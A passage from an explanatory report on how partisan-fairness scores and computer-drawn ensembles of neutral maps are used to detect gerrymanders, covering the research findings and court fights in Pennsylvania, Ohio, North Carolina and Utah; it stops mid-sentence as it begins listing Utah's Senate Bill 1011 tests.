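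The efficiency gap was also a weak constraint in some places. In the Texas House, limiting it lowered the maximum number of Republican seats from 124 to 123. Republicans lead comfortably in Texas, and the winner's bonus already entitles a party with such a lead to a large majority.

Ratliff and colleagues call a score "gameable" if, on at least one map, a party can win as many seats with the limit as without it. All four scores are gameable by this definition, but it includes some harmless cases, such as the Democratic result for Pennsylvania's House. Democrats got 98 of 203 seats, or 48%, on votes from the nearly tied 2016 US Senate race. That number is extreme only compared with the other maps the search could find, none of which gave Democrats a majority. Allowing a party about half the seats for about half the vote is not a serious failure. The Republican row is stronger evidence, because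 a map could satisfy the efficiency-gap limit and still give Republicans 123 seats, or 61%, on the same votes.

The numbers are also approximate. In three cases, the search found one more seat with a limit than without one, so the true maximums may be a little higher than those in the table. The population rules were also looser than the law allows. Congressional districts could differ from the ideal size by 5%, and state legislative districts by 12%, because the program kept getting stuck at 10%. These looser rules may have helped some maps pass. Republicans could win 11 of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional seats within the efficiency-gap limit, although winning that many on a nearly even vote would produce a gap of roughly 10% if turnout were equal across districts. The districts they won must therefore have had fewer voters, on average, than the others.

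The election results were from 2014 to 2018, with only one set for each state. That matters little for studying how the scores behave, but the seat totals are not a reliable guide to what either party could win now.

### Several scores at once

If one score is too loose a limit, a legislature could require several. The study offers limited evidence on this. Ratliff and her colleagues searched the unrestricted runs by hand and found maps for both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature that reached the Democratic maximum with all four scores in range. They concluded that using more than one metric does not fully solve the problem.

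These maps show that a party can reach its maximum in some places while passing all four tests. But those maximums were 98 of 203 seats in the House and 27 of 50 in the Senate, both close to half. The study never ran the search with all four limits in force, so it does not show how many seats a determined mapmaker could win under all four in Michigan or Texas. A map that passes all four limits also passes each one, so the combined maximum cannot be higher than the lowest maximum for any single score. That limits Michigan's Republicans to about eight seats.

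Another option is to tighten the limits on the efficiency gap, the declination and the GEO ratio. This would rule out more extreme maps, since all three scores tended to move away from zero as one party's seats increased. But zero is not neutral in every state. When the same three researchers drew maps of Pennsylvania's House without regard to votes, every map had an efficiency gap that favored Republicans. A narrow band around zero would therefore exclude ordinary maps and help Democrats. A band centered on what is normal for the state would treat the parties differently on paper, and somebody would first have to draw thousands of neutral maps to find that center.

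Tightening the limit on the mean-median difference would accomplish almost nothing. In Texas, the unrestricted search for Democratic seats produced congressional maps with seven to 16 Democratic seats, and every map was within the 8% limit. Maps with a nearly perfect difference of about −0.003 gave Democrats anywhere from eight to 16 seats.

How much a second score adds also depends on how often it conflicts with the first. Ramsay (2025), in *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'*, compared eight scores on 4.62 million computer-drawn maps of seven states, checking only which party each map favored under each score. The mean-median difference differed from the declination on the favored party in about 5% of the maps, and from the efficiency gap in about 20%. The efficiency gap conflicted with simple proportionality on 15% of maps overall, but on 72% in Illinois, where Democrats often win more than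 a proportional share of seats but less than they would with the winner's bonus built into the efficiency gap.

One of Ramsay's maps of New York gives Democrats about five more of the state's 26 congressional seats than their vote share would suggest, but the mean-median difference and the declination both show a Republican advantage on the same map. About 65% of the state's voters are Democrats, and Ramsay writes that "there are simply too many Democrats to not pack them" into some districts. Both calculations are correct, because the party has more seats than its share of the vote while many of its voters live in districts where their votes make little difference.

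Adding a second score may restrict a mapmaker little if it nearly always agrees with the first on which party a map favors. A second score that measures something different can restrict the mapmaker much more, but in some states few ordinary maps will satisfy both, and the legislature has to decide which kind of unfairness it cares about. Ramsay's comparison covers only which party each score favors, so it cannot show how many maps would come close enough to zero on both.

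A legislature choosing one of the four scores defined here could most easily reject the mean-median difference. The efficiency gap has a stronger case. *Representation in District-Based Elections* finds that maps challenged or struck down in court are much more concentrated at the high end of the efficiency gap than at the high end of the other measures it considers. This finding may be partly circular, since challengers have used the efficiency gap as evidence, most prominently against Wisconsin's map in *Gill v. Whitford*. For a quick check when nobody can generate neutral maps for comparison, Ratliff and her colleagues prefer the GEO metric, which all three of them helped to create.

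### What a perfect symmetry score allows

The mean-median difference is one measure of *partisan symmetry*, the principle that a map should treat the parties alike. If Republicans would win 40% of the seats with 30% of the vote, then Democrats should too. Another measure is *partisan bias*, which is how far a party's share of seats would exceed one half if the statewide vote were tied. Analysts usually calculate it by uniform swing, shifting every district's vote by the same number of percentage points until the statewide vote is even.

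DeFord and Veomett considered a party with between 50% and 75% of the vote, assuming equal turnout in all districts. They showed that for any seat share from half to all of the seats, some arrangement of voters gives the party that share and a perfect mean-median score of zero. The same is true of partisan bias. A zero efficiency gap, by contrast, allows only one seat share for each vote share.

If turnout is equal across districts, a party with less than half of the vote cannot win a majority of seats under a map with a perfect symmetry score of zero. But turnout is never equal. In one recent California election, the congressional district with the highest turnout cast 4.4 times as many votes as the one with the lowest. DeFord and Veomett show that as the permitted difference in turnout grows, a perfect score becomes compatible with more results, until it allows nearly every combination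 of votes and seats.

The scores can also differ widely when the result is the same. In one of their examples, a party has 1% of the vote in one district, 51% in three and 91% in six. In another, it has 49% in one district, 59% in six and 99% in three. Both times it wins nine of the ten seats with 70% of the vote. The mean-median difference is +0.21 in the first case, a strong advantage for the party, and −0.11 in the second, a disadvantage.

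Results from real elections matter more than constructed examples. DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing partisan symmetry*, generated sequences of 100,000 maps by computer. For Texas, they used the 2012 US Senate race, in which the Republican won about 58% of the vote. More than 98% of the congressional maps gave Republicans between 22 and 27 of the 36 seats. Maps with 30 Republican seats were extremely rare, but they were more common among maps with a mean-median difference near zero than among all the maps.

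The North Carolina analysis used the 2016 Senate race, in which Republicans received about 53%. The mean-median difference worked better here, since it was consistently higher for the maps with the most Republican seats. Even so, hundreds of maps with nearly perfect symmetry scores gave Republicans ten of the 13 seats, the target that the state's Republican leaders had set. Some maps gave Republicans 11 seats, and several of these were among the best 3% on the partisan Gini score, a stricter measure that compares the parties at every level of the vote and is zero only if the map treats them identically throughout.

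The population limit in these experiments was 2%, tighter than in the short-burst study, and DeFord and colleagues say that mapmakers could easily reduce the difference to one person without changing the other scores much. An efficiency-gap limit of 8% would have ruled out the extreme maps. Assuming equal turnout, winning ten of 13 seats with 53% of the vote gives a gap of about 21%, and winning 30 of 36 with 58% gives about 17%.

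Results from two states could be flukes, so DeFord and Veomett repeated the test, using a short-burst search for extreme seat totals, on the same 18 maps that Ratliff and her colleagues had used. Neither the mean-median difference nor partisan bias reliably became more extreme on any of the 18 as a party won more seats. On Oklahoma's congressional map, the averages even moved in the wrong direction.

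Supporters of partisan symmetry can accept all of this, because symmetry defines fairness between parties and was never meant to limit how many seats one of them wins. In the 50-voter state, A wins all five districts with 60% of the vote, but supporters care that B would also win all five if it had 60%. DeFord and colleagues acknowledge that their results give no theoretical reason to reject symmetry as a definition of fairness, although in Utah a nearly perfect score required a Republican sweep.

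Katz, King and Rosenblatt, the political scientists who have done most to develop the theory, also object to how its critics tested it. In *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems* (2023), they argue that the problems come from relying on purely descriptive measures, which summarize the votes from a particular election. Statistical inference would instead estimate how the map is likely to perform over a range of elections, and how uncertain that estimate is. In *Rejoinder* (2023), they added that their critics had not addressed any of their corrections.

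DeFord and Veomett answer that the simple formulas are the ones people use. Two popular mapping programs calculate the scores with these formulas, as does the software researchers use to generate maps. In 2024, consultants appointed by Wisconsin's Supreme Court compared proposed maps partly by their partisan bias and wrote that "0 bias is preferable". A mapmaker who reads that has a reason to push the score toward zero, regardless of the theory behind it.

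The two sides are largely defending different things. Symmetry may be a sound account of fairness between parties, and a better statistical estimate would be a better proxy for it. But some people mainly want to prevent one party from taking an extreme share of the seats, and even a perfectly measured symmetry score doesn't capture that.

### When close races become the goal

Some reformers would rather have more competitive districts, where either party might win. They usually count the districts where each party has between 45% and 55% of the vote. *A Computational Approach to Measuring Vote Elasticity and Competitiveness* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2020) examines what else changes when a state selects maps with more of these districts.

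The side effects varied from state to state, and even between two maps of the same state. Among computer-drawn congressional maps of Wisconsin, the mean-median difference averaged 0.044 overall but 0.014 for the maps with the most competitive districts, so selecting for competition brought the score closer to zero. In Virginia's state Senate, selecting for competition nearly doubled the average, from 0.009 to 0.016, in the Republicans' favor. In Massachusetts, more competitive state Senate districts meant slightly more seats for Democrats, who were already dominant. The easiest way to create a close race there is to take scarce Republican voters out of the few districts that lean Republican.

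An optimizer can go much further than selection. *Drawing Competitive Districts in Redistricting* (Chuang, Hanguir and Stein, 2024) used a program that reassigned one precinct at a time, favoring changes that made districts more competitive and more compact. In North Carolina, it found a map in which all 14 congressional districts were within the 45–55% band. With the 2020 presidential votes, each party would have won seven districts, very close to its share of the vote.

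The program achieved this by cracking, dividing the heavily Democratic areas of Charlotte and Raleigh-Durham among many districts, some with badly contorted boundaries. (In Arizona, a similar map required no significant loss of compactness.) The balance is also fragile. Chuang and colleagues point out that either party would take all 14 seats if it won 55% of the statewide vote. The efficiency gap would then jump from about zero to 0.40, but the mean-median difference would not change, because a uniform swing moves the mean and the median by the same amount.

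Missouri voters approved a different definition of competitiveness in 2018. Their constitutional amendment required the state to calculate the efficiency gap for each proposed legislative map, first using an average of past votes and then after shifting those votes by one, two, three, four and five points toward each party. All 11 results had to be as close to zero as practicable.

The rule limits the number of close races, though it sounds like a demand for them. To keep the efficiency gap at zero, a party's seat share must change by two points for every point its vote share changes. Over the ten-point range of the shifts, 20% of the seats must therefore change hands, and these are the seats where the party's vote share is between 45% and 55%. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon calculate that in Missouri's 163-member House, the rule requires 32 or 33 close districts and at least 130 safe ones.

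They also applied the same rule to maps of eight districts in which Democrats have about 40% of the vote. A map with Democratic shares of 22% in five districts, 49.5% in one and 80% in two would get a perfect score for competitiveness, and a map with more close races would score worse.

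## Comparing a map with thousands of neutral maps

A fixed limit on a fairness score has to suit every state, although what is normal differs from one state to the next. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating an *ensemble*, a large set of computer-drawn maps that follow the stated rules and ignore votes, and using it as a baseline. The comparison has four steps:

1. Turn the legal rules into conditions that a program can check.
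2. Generate thousands of maps that meet those conditions, without giving the program any election data.
3. Apply the same past votes to every map and calculate a statistic for each, such as the number of seats Democrats would win.
4. See where the proposed map falls among the results. If it is far out in one tail, it is an *outlier*.

The baseline reflects the state's political geography, because every neutral map divides the same voters living in the same places. When Ratliff and colleagues generated 5,000 neutral congressional maps of Massachusetts, none had a Republican seat and all failed the fixed 8% limit on the efficiency gap. An ensemble test would instead classify a map with no Republican seats as ordinary.

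The test can also compare how many seats a party wins under each map, because the votes are the same for every map in the ensemble. A law could hardly set a maximum number of seats in advance, since the right number depends on how many votes the party gets.

### Drawing maps at random

In *Recombination*, DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019) treat a state as a network of precincts, with a link between each pair of neighbors. A district is contiguous if its precincts are connected, and a map is compact if its district lines cut few links. The program that draws the maps keeps precincts whole, so district populations usually have to match only within 1% or 2%. A mapmaker could even them out later by splitting a few precincts. Rules against considering party or incumbency are the easiest to encode, because the programmer just leaves out those data.

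Earlier programs changed a map slowly, by moving one precinct at a time across a district line. On a grid of 10,000 squares, the outline of the starting map was still visible after a million moves. The districts also developed long tendrils, because there are far more ways to draw a winding boundary than a short one.

Recombination redraws two whole districts at each step:

1. Merge two neighboring districts.
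2. Draw a random *spanning tree* of the merged area, which is a set of links that connects all its precincts without forming any loops.
3. Look for a link whose removal would leave two pieces with nearly equal populations. If there is none, draw another tree.
4. Cut that link, and make the two pieces the new districts.

In the 50-voter state, for example, the program might merge two of the row-pair districts into a block of 20 squares, draw a tree through all 20, and cut it into two new sets of ten. Each piece of the tree is connected, so the new districts are always contiguous.

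They also tend to be compact, because a compact area has more spanning trees than a thin one. Four squares in a two-by-two block have four spanning trees, while four squares in a row have only one. The difference grows with size. DeFord and his coauthors compared two ways of halving a grid of 2,500 squares, one tidy and one winding, and found that a recombination step was more than 10^900 times as likely to produce the tidy one.

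In their experiments, results were stable after tens of thousands of steps, which took between a few hours and a few days on a laptop. No theorem guarantees that this many steps is enough in general. In *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function*, Gold (2026) constructed starting maps from which the method stalls for an exponentially long time.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans* (McCartan and Imai, 2020) adapts sequential Monte Carlo to redistricting. The method builds many maps side by side, each starting as an undivided state. The program uses a spanning tree to split one district off each map, then a second, and so on until every map is complete. Along the way it weights each partial map, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones, so that the finished set approximates a distribution the analyst chose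 in advance.

Because of the copying, many finished maps can share districts. *Repetition effects in a Sequential Monte Carlo sampler* (2024) therefore warns against using a ready-made ensemble to answer a new question about individual districts. Such questions sometimes come up late in a case. For example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court strongly discouraged splitting Pittsburgh between two districts, but this preference emerged long after the experts' first analyses.

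### A test that starts from the proposed map

Both methods need a representative sample, and it is hard to prove that a sample is representative. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, found a test that does not need one. It starts from the proposed map, makes a long series of small random changes, and checks how the original ranks among all the maps along the way. If the original is among the most extreme fraction ε of them, then the probability of seeing this for a map drawn at random from the valid ones is at most

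p = √(2ε)

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the original map is the most extreme one on the walk. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn map is more extreme than every other map on a walk of k steps starting from it. The walk is reversible, meaning that any sequence of maps is as likely as the same sequence in reverse. Each map on the walk can therefore count as the start of two walks, one forward and one backward, and it is the most extreme on both with probability at least p². The walk contains k + 1 maps and only one of them can be the most extreme, so (k + 1)p² is at most 1. For a walk of a million steps, p is at most about one in 1,000.

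The mathematicians applied the test to Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, using votes from the 2012 presidential election. They obtained p-values between about one in 4,000 and one in 1.2 million, depending on the compactness rule and the statistic. Under one compactness rule, the walk passed through more than a trillion maps, and the Democratic share of the vote varied more between districts on the real map than on any other. *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map* (2017) applied the same test to Wisconsin and obtained p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0008.

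The test detects maps that almost any small change would make less extreme, as one would expect of a carefully tuned map. A court cannot use it to estimate how many seats each party would normally win. Even after a trillion steps, several of Pennsylvania's districts had barely moved. A tiny p-value is also compatible with a small advantage, because the test does not separate the size of the effect from the strength of the evidence. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019) addresses this problem.

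### Pennsylvania's map in court

In the 2012 election, the first under that Pennsylvania map, Democratic candidates won 50.2% of the vote and five of the 18 seats. The League of Women Voters sued in 2017, and two of its experts compared the map with computer-drawn alternatives. Jowei Chen generated two sets of 500 maps, following rules on population, contiguity, compactness, and splits of counties and towns. In the second set, he also limited how many incumbents could share a district. Wesley Pegden, one of the inventors of the p-value test, ran it for a trillion steps. According to McCartan and Imai, both experts concluded that the map was an extreme outlier in its seat totals, shapes, and splits.

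Wendy Tam Cho, the expert for the Republican legislative leaders, objected that Chen had not specified the distribution he was sampling from, so his 1,000 maps might differ systematically from the full range of lawful ones. This is a fair criticism of Chen's method, and later sampling methods are meant to address it by specifying the target distribution in advance. She also argued, correctly, that Pegden had explored only maps close to the original, but his theorem allows for this.

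The state's Supreme Court struck down the map in January 2018, relying partly on these analyses. Republican leaders then proposed their much tidier replacement, but Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, refused to submit it to the court because he considered it another gerrymander. The court adopted its own map.

### Which scores work inside an ensemble

An analyst can calculate any fairness score for every map in an ensemble, so scores that fail as fixed limits might still be useful for comparison. In their third study, Ratliff and colleagues generated 20,000 neutral maps for each of their 18 combinations of state and chamber. They then checked whether the map in force was an outlier on each score, and whether it was an outlier in the number of Democratic seats.

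The efficiency gap, the declination and the GEO metric all gave the same result as the seat count, but the mean-median difference did not. It made three maps (the Pennsylvania House, the Michigan House and the Texas Senate) look like outliers when no other measure did, and it missed Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which was an outlier on every other measure. According to the study, no score was a better indicator than counting seats.

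For the efficiency gap, this follows almost directly from the formula. With equal turnout, the gap depends only on a party's shares of the seats and the vote. Every map in an ensemble has the same statewide vote, so the gap ranks maps exactly as the seat count does. In Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay's *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025), the correlation between the two was 0.99 in absolute value. The mean-median difference measures symmetry, so it need not agree with the seat count, but its failure to flag the Pennsylvania map is a more serious flaw.

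### Choosing the best map that passes

Suppose a state accepts any map whose seat total falls within the middle 95% of an ensemble. A party could generate 1,000 neutral maps with free software, rank them by how well it would do under each, discard the best 25 and propose the 26th. That map would follow every rule and pass the test, even though the party chose it entirely for partisan effect. Pegden's test would probably miss it too, because nobody would have tuned its boundaries precinct by precinct.

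How much the party drawing the lines can gain depends on how widely the neutral maps vary. Keeping a map within their range limits the size of the advantage, but the party can still choose which side benefits. Similarly, a penalty for drifting from earlier behavior limits how much an AI model changes in training but doesn't make the reward more accurate.

Ohio adopted congressional maps in 2021, 2022 and 2025, all favorable to Republicans. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compares them with 20,000 neutral maps. On the votes from the 2018 governor's race, in which Democrats won 47.9%, the neutral maps typically gave Democrats between five and eight of the 15 seats, and most often seven. A Republican mapmaker could therefore hold Democrats to five seats, or a Democratic one could give them eight, and either map would be within the usual range. The 2021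 map gave Democrats four seats and the 2025 map gave them three, both below that range. The 2022 map gave them five, so it would pass a test based on that range and that election, even though five is two fewer seats than the most common neutral result.

A mapmaker could also look for a map that is extreme in ways the usual statistics do not detect. DeFord and colleagues listed as an open question whether someone who knows how the sampler works could find one.

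### The rules and votes behind the baseline

Somebody has to decide which rules to encode and how strictly. Tapp and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by generating 315 ensembles, 15 for each of three chambers in seven states. Changing the population tolerance had no noticeable effect. Making the program favor whole counties more strongly sometimes had an effect, but it helped Democrats in some places and hurt them in others. The largest change in Democrats' average seat count was 0.74, in North Carolina's 120-member House. The average number of competitive seats in Wisconsin's 99-member Assembly changed by almost three.

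Shifts of less than one seat in the average would not explain why Ohio's 2025 map was four seats below the most common result. They could matter for a map near the edge of the band, and a legislature could exploit this by testing several versions of a county rule and then announcing the one that moves the baseline in its favor.

Ohio's legislature never stated all its nonpartisan criteria, so Herschlag and colleagues inferred them from the official maps. They adjusted their main ensemble until it resembled the 2025 map in compactness and in how well it kept cities and villages together. This gives the mapmaker the benefit of the doubt, since it treats the map's own nonpartisan features as legitimate. Ensembles based on other versions of the rules led to similar conclusions. They also examined 104 maps submitted by the public. Some were extreme gerrymanders, but the median one was roughly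 in line with the ensembles, which is some evidence that computer-drawn maps resemble what people would draw.

The choice of election can matter more than the choice of rules. *Mathematical Analysis of Redistricting in Utah* (2021) compared the state's 2011 congressional map with an ensemble of neutral maps, using two sets of votes. With votes for governor, the map favored Republicans more than 47% of the neutral maps did, which put it near the middle. With votes for Senate, it favored Republicans more than 98% of the neutral maps did. An expert could support either side by reporting only one of these results. Using many elections, as the Ohio study did with 31, makes such selective reporting harder.

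### Safe seats and paired incumbents

A seat count treats a district won with 51% of the vote the same as one won with 60%, but the difference matters to a party that wants to keep its majority for a decade. *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (2017) found that the state's 2011 Assembly map became an outlier only when Democrats won more than about 50% to 52% of the statewide vote. At that point most neutral maps would have changed control of the chamber, but the real one preserved the Republican majority. Testing the map only on an election in which Democrats did worse could have missed its main effect.

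Analysts can look for such protection by comparing *ordered vote shares*. They sort the districts on each map from most Republican to most Democratic and record the range of vote shares at each rank across the ensemble. On a map with packing and cracking, the disadvantaged party's strongest districts are unusually strong, and the districts ranked just below them are unusually weak.

This pattern appears on all three Ohio maps. Their two most Democratic districts were more Democratic than those on 90% to 95% of the neutral maps, depending on the election. The next three contained unusually many Republicans. The 2022 map produced a normal seat count in the 2018 governor's race, but those three districts held a larger share of the state's Republican voters than on 98% of the neutral maps. The same was true for every earlier election in the study. The 2022 map was also unusual in how many seats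 each party would win with the same share of the vote. Averaged over all 31 elections, the gap between the parties was larger on only 16 of the 20,000 neutral maps.

Ordered shares can also show how meeting a threshold affects other districts. In 2011, Virginia's legislature drew 12 House of Delegates districts in which at least 55% of voting-age residents were Black. Federal courts later found that the 55% threshold was unnecessarily high in 11 of them. When DeFord and colleagues ranked the districts in that part of the state by their Black share, the top 12 were above the neutral range and the next 13 were below it. The legislature had met its target by taking Black voters out of districts where they might also have had influence.

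With 15 ranks and 31 elections to check, though, even a neutral map will look unusual in some places. Chikina and colleagues chose two simple statistics partly to make clear that they had not tried many and reported only the ones that worked. The Ohio result is convincing mainly because the same three ranks stand out in almost every election. Looking at several ranks together also makes the test harder to evade. A mapmaker might keep every district within the normal range for its rank, but the map can still be rare if several neighboring ranks all lean the same way.

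An unusual map may not protect the party that drew it. Herschlag and colleagues think Ohio's 2025 map was meant to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but a strong Democratic swing in 2026 produced seven Republicans and eight Democrats. Using their estimate of that year's votes for governor, of which Democrats won 54%, the map would have given Democrats ten seats, one more than the most common neutral result. The extra seat came from a district where the Republican margin was thinner than usual for its rank. The ordered vote shares from earlier elections suggest that the map favored Republicans and the swing overcame that advantage, though the 2026 result alone could make the map look fair.

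Neither seat counts nor ordered shares show which incumbents a map puts in the same district. Georgia's Democrats put half of the Republicans in the state House into districts with other incumbents, and a sampler without home addresses could not have detected it. An analyst could add the addresses afterward and count the pairings on each neutral map. Chen instead made protecting incumbents a rule in his second set of Pennsylvania maps, to test whether that goal could explain the actual map's partisan effect. Ratliff and colleagues left out both incumbency and durability because they considered winning seats the basic goal of a gerrymander.

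### Typical maps and fair maps

An outlier may be fairer than the neutral maps it is compared with. None of the neutral congressional maps of Massachusetts had a Republican seat, but Ratliff and colleagues found a map with one by using their optimizer to search for Republican seats. That map is an outlier by any reasonable cutoff, yet it brings the delegation closer to Republicans' share of the vote. A typical map can also be unfair. With votes from the 2018 governor's race, Ohio's neutral maps gave Democrats fewer seats on average than their proportional share, and a legislature could adopt one of those maps for that reason.

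Defenders of the method reply that it was never a definition of fairness. DeFord and colleagues point out that it does not assume that the people who draw districts behave randomly. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), an ensemble study of New Hampshire, treats an extreme result as evidence about the mapmaker's intentions. The encoded rules and the state's geography do not easily explain an outlier map, so some other goal probably shaped it. That goal could be partisan gain, proportionality or the protection of minority voters, and the state can be asked to say which. The judges in Georgia's population case similarly looked for a legitimate policy behind the deviations.

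This reply works well where the law forbids drawing districts to favor a party, because a court then has to establish intent. It is less helpful where the law requires a fair result, since the neutral baseline includes any disadvantage that geography creates. Even where intent is the legal test, a typical seat count is only weak evidence that a map was drawn without partisan intent, because a party can choose its favorite from the many maps with typical seat counts.

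## When fairness thresholds became law: Ohio, North Carolina and Utah

Three states have set numerical fairness thresholds for district maps. Ohio put a ratio of seats in its constitution, North Carolina's Supreme Court suggested two limits, and Utah's legislature wrote its own tests into a statute. In each state, Republicans controlled the mapmaking and produced a map that met the thresholds by their own calculation, but judges rejected it.

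### Ohio's Democratic-leaning districts

In 2015, Ohio voters amended the state constitution to change how the state draws state legislative districts. A commission of seven officials, five of them Republicans in 2021, must attempt to make the share of districts favoring each party correspond closely to voters' statewide preferences over the previous ten years. Republicans had won about 54% of the vote in statewide elections over that period, and Democrats about 46%. A proportional plan would therefore have 53 or 54 Republican-leaning districts out of 99 in the House, and about 18 out of 33 in the Senate.

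The commission's first plan favored Republicans in 62 House seats and 23 Senate seats, or 64% of the total. To justify this, the commission noted that Republicans had won 54% of the statewide vote and 13 of the 16 statewide elections, or 81%, and concluded that the voters' preference lay between those two percentages. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected the plan by four votes to three in *League of Women Voters of Ohio v. Ohio Redistricting Commission* (2022). The majority reasoned that preferences are measured by how people voted, not by how many elections a party won.

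The commission then moved toward the target in two steps:

| Plan | House, Republican–Democratic | Senate, Republican–Democratic | Narrowly Democratic House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, January 2022 | 57–42 | 20–13 | 12 between 50% and 51% |
| Third, February 2022 | 54–45 | 18–15 | 19 between 50% and 52% |

The commission counted 42 House districts in its second plan as Democratic-leaning, but in 12 of them the Democratic share of past votes was between 50% and 51%. No Republican-leaning district was that close. Without those 12, 57 districts leaned Republican and 30 leaned Democratic. The court held that the commission could not count toss-ups as districts whose voters favor Democrats, and had to either leave them out of the calculation or divide them between the parties in line with the statewide vote.

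The third plan almost exactly matched the required ratio but had even more toss-ups. Seven of the 15 Democratic-leaning Senate districts were also between 50% and 52%, and again no Republican-leaning district was in that range. Democrats would keep only 26 of their 45 House seats if every district moved two points toward Republicans, but would gain no seats from an equal shift in their favor.

The dissenting justices objected that the constitution has no separate category for competitive districts. In ordinary English, a district where Democrats usually get 50.5% of the vote slightly favors Democrats. The dissenters' reading fits the text, but it lets a commission satisfy the ratio while giving one party nearly all the seats it could lose in a small swing.

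The court rejected the third plan in March and a lightly edited fourth plan in April. The commission then resubmitted the third plan, and the court rejected it again in May. By then Ohio had held its spring primary without any state legislative races. A federal panel voted two to one to order the state to use the third plan, which election officials had already begun preparing for. Ohio therefore voted in November 2022 under a plan that its Supreme Court had twice found unconstitutional.

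Republicans won 67 of the 99 Ohio House seats, 13 more than the plan had officially counted as Republican-leaning. J. D. Vance won the US Senate race on the same day with about 53% of the vote, close to the Republican average for the previous decade. Governor Mike DeWine's 25-point victory may have helped other Republicans on the ballot, so the plan alone may not explain all 13 extra seats.

### North Carolina's 1% and 7%

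North Carolina's limits began as a court's tentative suggestion. In February 2022, the state's Supreme Court voted four to three in *Harper v. Hall* to strike down the legislature's congressional and state legislative maps. The congressional map would probably have given Republicans ten of 14 seats in a closely divided state. The majority held that the state constitution guarantees voters substantially equal voting power regardless of party. It declined to set an exact test but suggested that a mean-median difference of 1% or less, or an efficiency gap below 7%, might be a workable threshold for presuming a map lawful.

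Republican legislators passed new maps within two weeks. For their congressional map they reported an efficiency gap of about 5.3% and a mean-median difference of about 0.6%, both inside the limits. The trial court's three special masters then asked four outside advisers to check the maps. The advisers used other sets of past elections and got different scores, and the trial judges concluded that the congressional map was not satisfactorily within either limit.

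The choice of elections can determine whether a map passes. In a state with 14 districts and equal turnout in each, one more Republican seat raises the efficiency gap by 7.1 points, and one more point of the statewide Republican vote lowers it by two. A map that gives Republicans eight seats passes with a gap of 5.1% if they averaged 51% of the vote in the chosen elections, but fails with a gap of 7.1% if they averaged 50%. If they averaged 54%, even a map with nine Republican seats would pass.

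A uniform swing does not change the mean-median difference, but nearly every candidate is stronger than usual in some places and weaker in others, which does change it. A limit of one percentage point is small enough that this variation can decide whether a map passes, so a legislature that can choose which elections to use has a good chance of finding some that produce a passing score.

The trial judges approved the legislature's new state House and Senate maps but replaced the congressional map with one from the special masters. Each party won seven seats under that map in November 2022. That December, the Supreme Court upheld the decisions on the congressional and state House maps but reversed the approval of the state Senate map, again by four to three. The majority explained that the two limits were evidence about whether voters had equal power, and that meeting them did not settle the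 question.

The December ruling kept the numerical limits from replacing their original purpose, but it also meant that a legislature could meet the court's suggested limits and still lose. Republicans had won two seats on the court in the November election, giving them a five-to-two majority. The new majority reheard the case and reversed the ruling in April 2023, holding that North Carolina's courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims. It treated the experts' conflicting scores as evidence that judges had no manageable standard to apply.

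The differing scores show that the two limits were incomplete, because nobody had specified which elections to use. A standard might still work if it named the elections in advance, or required a map to pass under most of a long list of them. The legislature drew another congressional map in October 2023, and Republicans won ten of the 14 seats in 2024.

### The Utah paradox

Utah's dispute was about the test itself. In 2018, voters approved Proposition 4, which banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party. It required the legislature to check its maps with the best available scientific methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry". The following year, DeFord and colleagues warned that the usual symmetry scores would reward Utah maps that shut Democrats out completely, a problem they called the Utah paradox.

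Utah has four congressional districts and a large Republican majority, with most Democrats living in and around Salt Lake City. Suppose Republicans have 64% of the vote statewide. These two invented maps divide the same voters differently:

| | Map with a Democratic district | Republican sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share in each district | 43%, 69%, 71%, 73% | 56%, 60%, 69%, 71% |
| Seats, Republican–Democratic | 3–1 | 4–0 |
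| Shares after a shift to a tied election | 29%, 55%, 57%, 59% | 42%, 46%, 55%, 57% |
| Seats in the tied election | 3–1 | 2–2 |
| Mean-median difference | +6 points | +0.5 points |

To measure partisan bias here, the analyst subtracts 14 points from the Republican share in every district to tie the statewide vote, and counts the seats each party would win. The map with a Democratic district appears biased toward Republicans because they would win three of the four seats. The map that gives Republicans all four seats in the actual vote has no bias by this measure because each party would win two.

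Republicans win a district in the imaginary tie exactly when it is more Republican than the state. With four districts, the test therefore requires two districts above the state's average Republican share and two below. One strongly Democratic district pulls the average down, which tends to leave the other three above it. The easiest way to get a second district below the average is to divide Democratic voters between two districts, but in a heavily Republican state there are usually too few of them to win both, and they may win neither.

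DeFord and colleagues showed that the mean-median difference has a similar problem, which follows from algebra. Let *a* be the Republican share in the least Republican of the four districts and *d* the share in the most Republican. With equal turnout,

Median − mean = mean − (a + d) ÷ 2

If Democrats win a seat, *a* is at most 50%. In Utah's 2016 US Senate race, the Republican mean was 71.55%. Even a district made of the most Republican precincts in the whole state, connected or not, would have been only 88.8% Republican, so *d* cannot be higher than that. The difference is therefore at least

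71.55 − (50 + 88.8) ÷ 2 = 2.15 points

The same limits rule out two Democratic seats, because Republican shares of 50% in two districts and 88.8% in the other two would average only 69.4%, less than the Republicans' actual share.

On those votes, then, every map with a Democratic seat has a score that indicates a Republican advantage of more than two points. The researchers also generated a sequence of 100,000 maps by computer, and every map in it with a Democratic seat had a mean-median difference above 3.4 points and a partisan bias of at least 25%. The 2016 race was unusual, with a weak Democratic candidate, so the exact figures would change with other votes.

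### Senate Bill 1011

Utah's legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020 and the next year adopted a congressional map that divided Salt Lake County among all four districts. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that lawmakers could not freely undo a government reform that voters had passed. In August 2025, a trial judge restored Proposition 4 and threw out the map. On October 6, the legislature passed a replacement, Map C, and Senate Bill 1011, which defined how to decide whether a map unduly favors a party. The same judge blocked both in November (Gibson, *Ruling and Order*, 2025).

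The bill set three tests for congressional maps:

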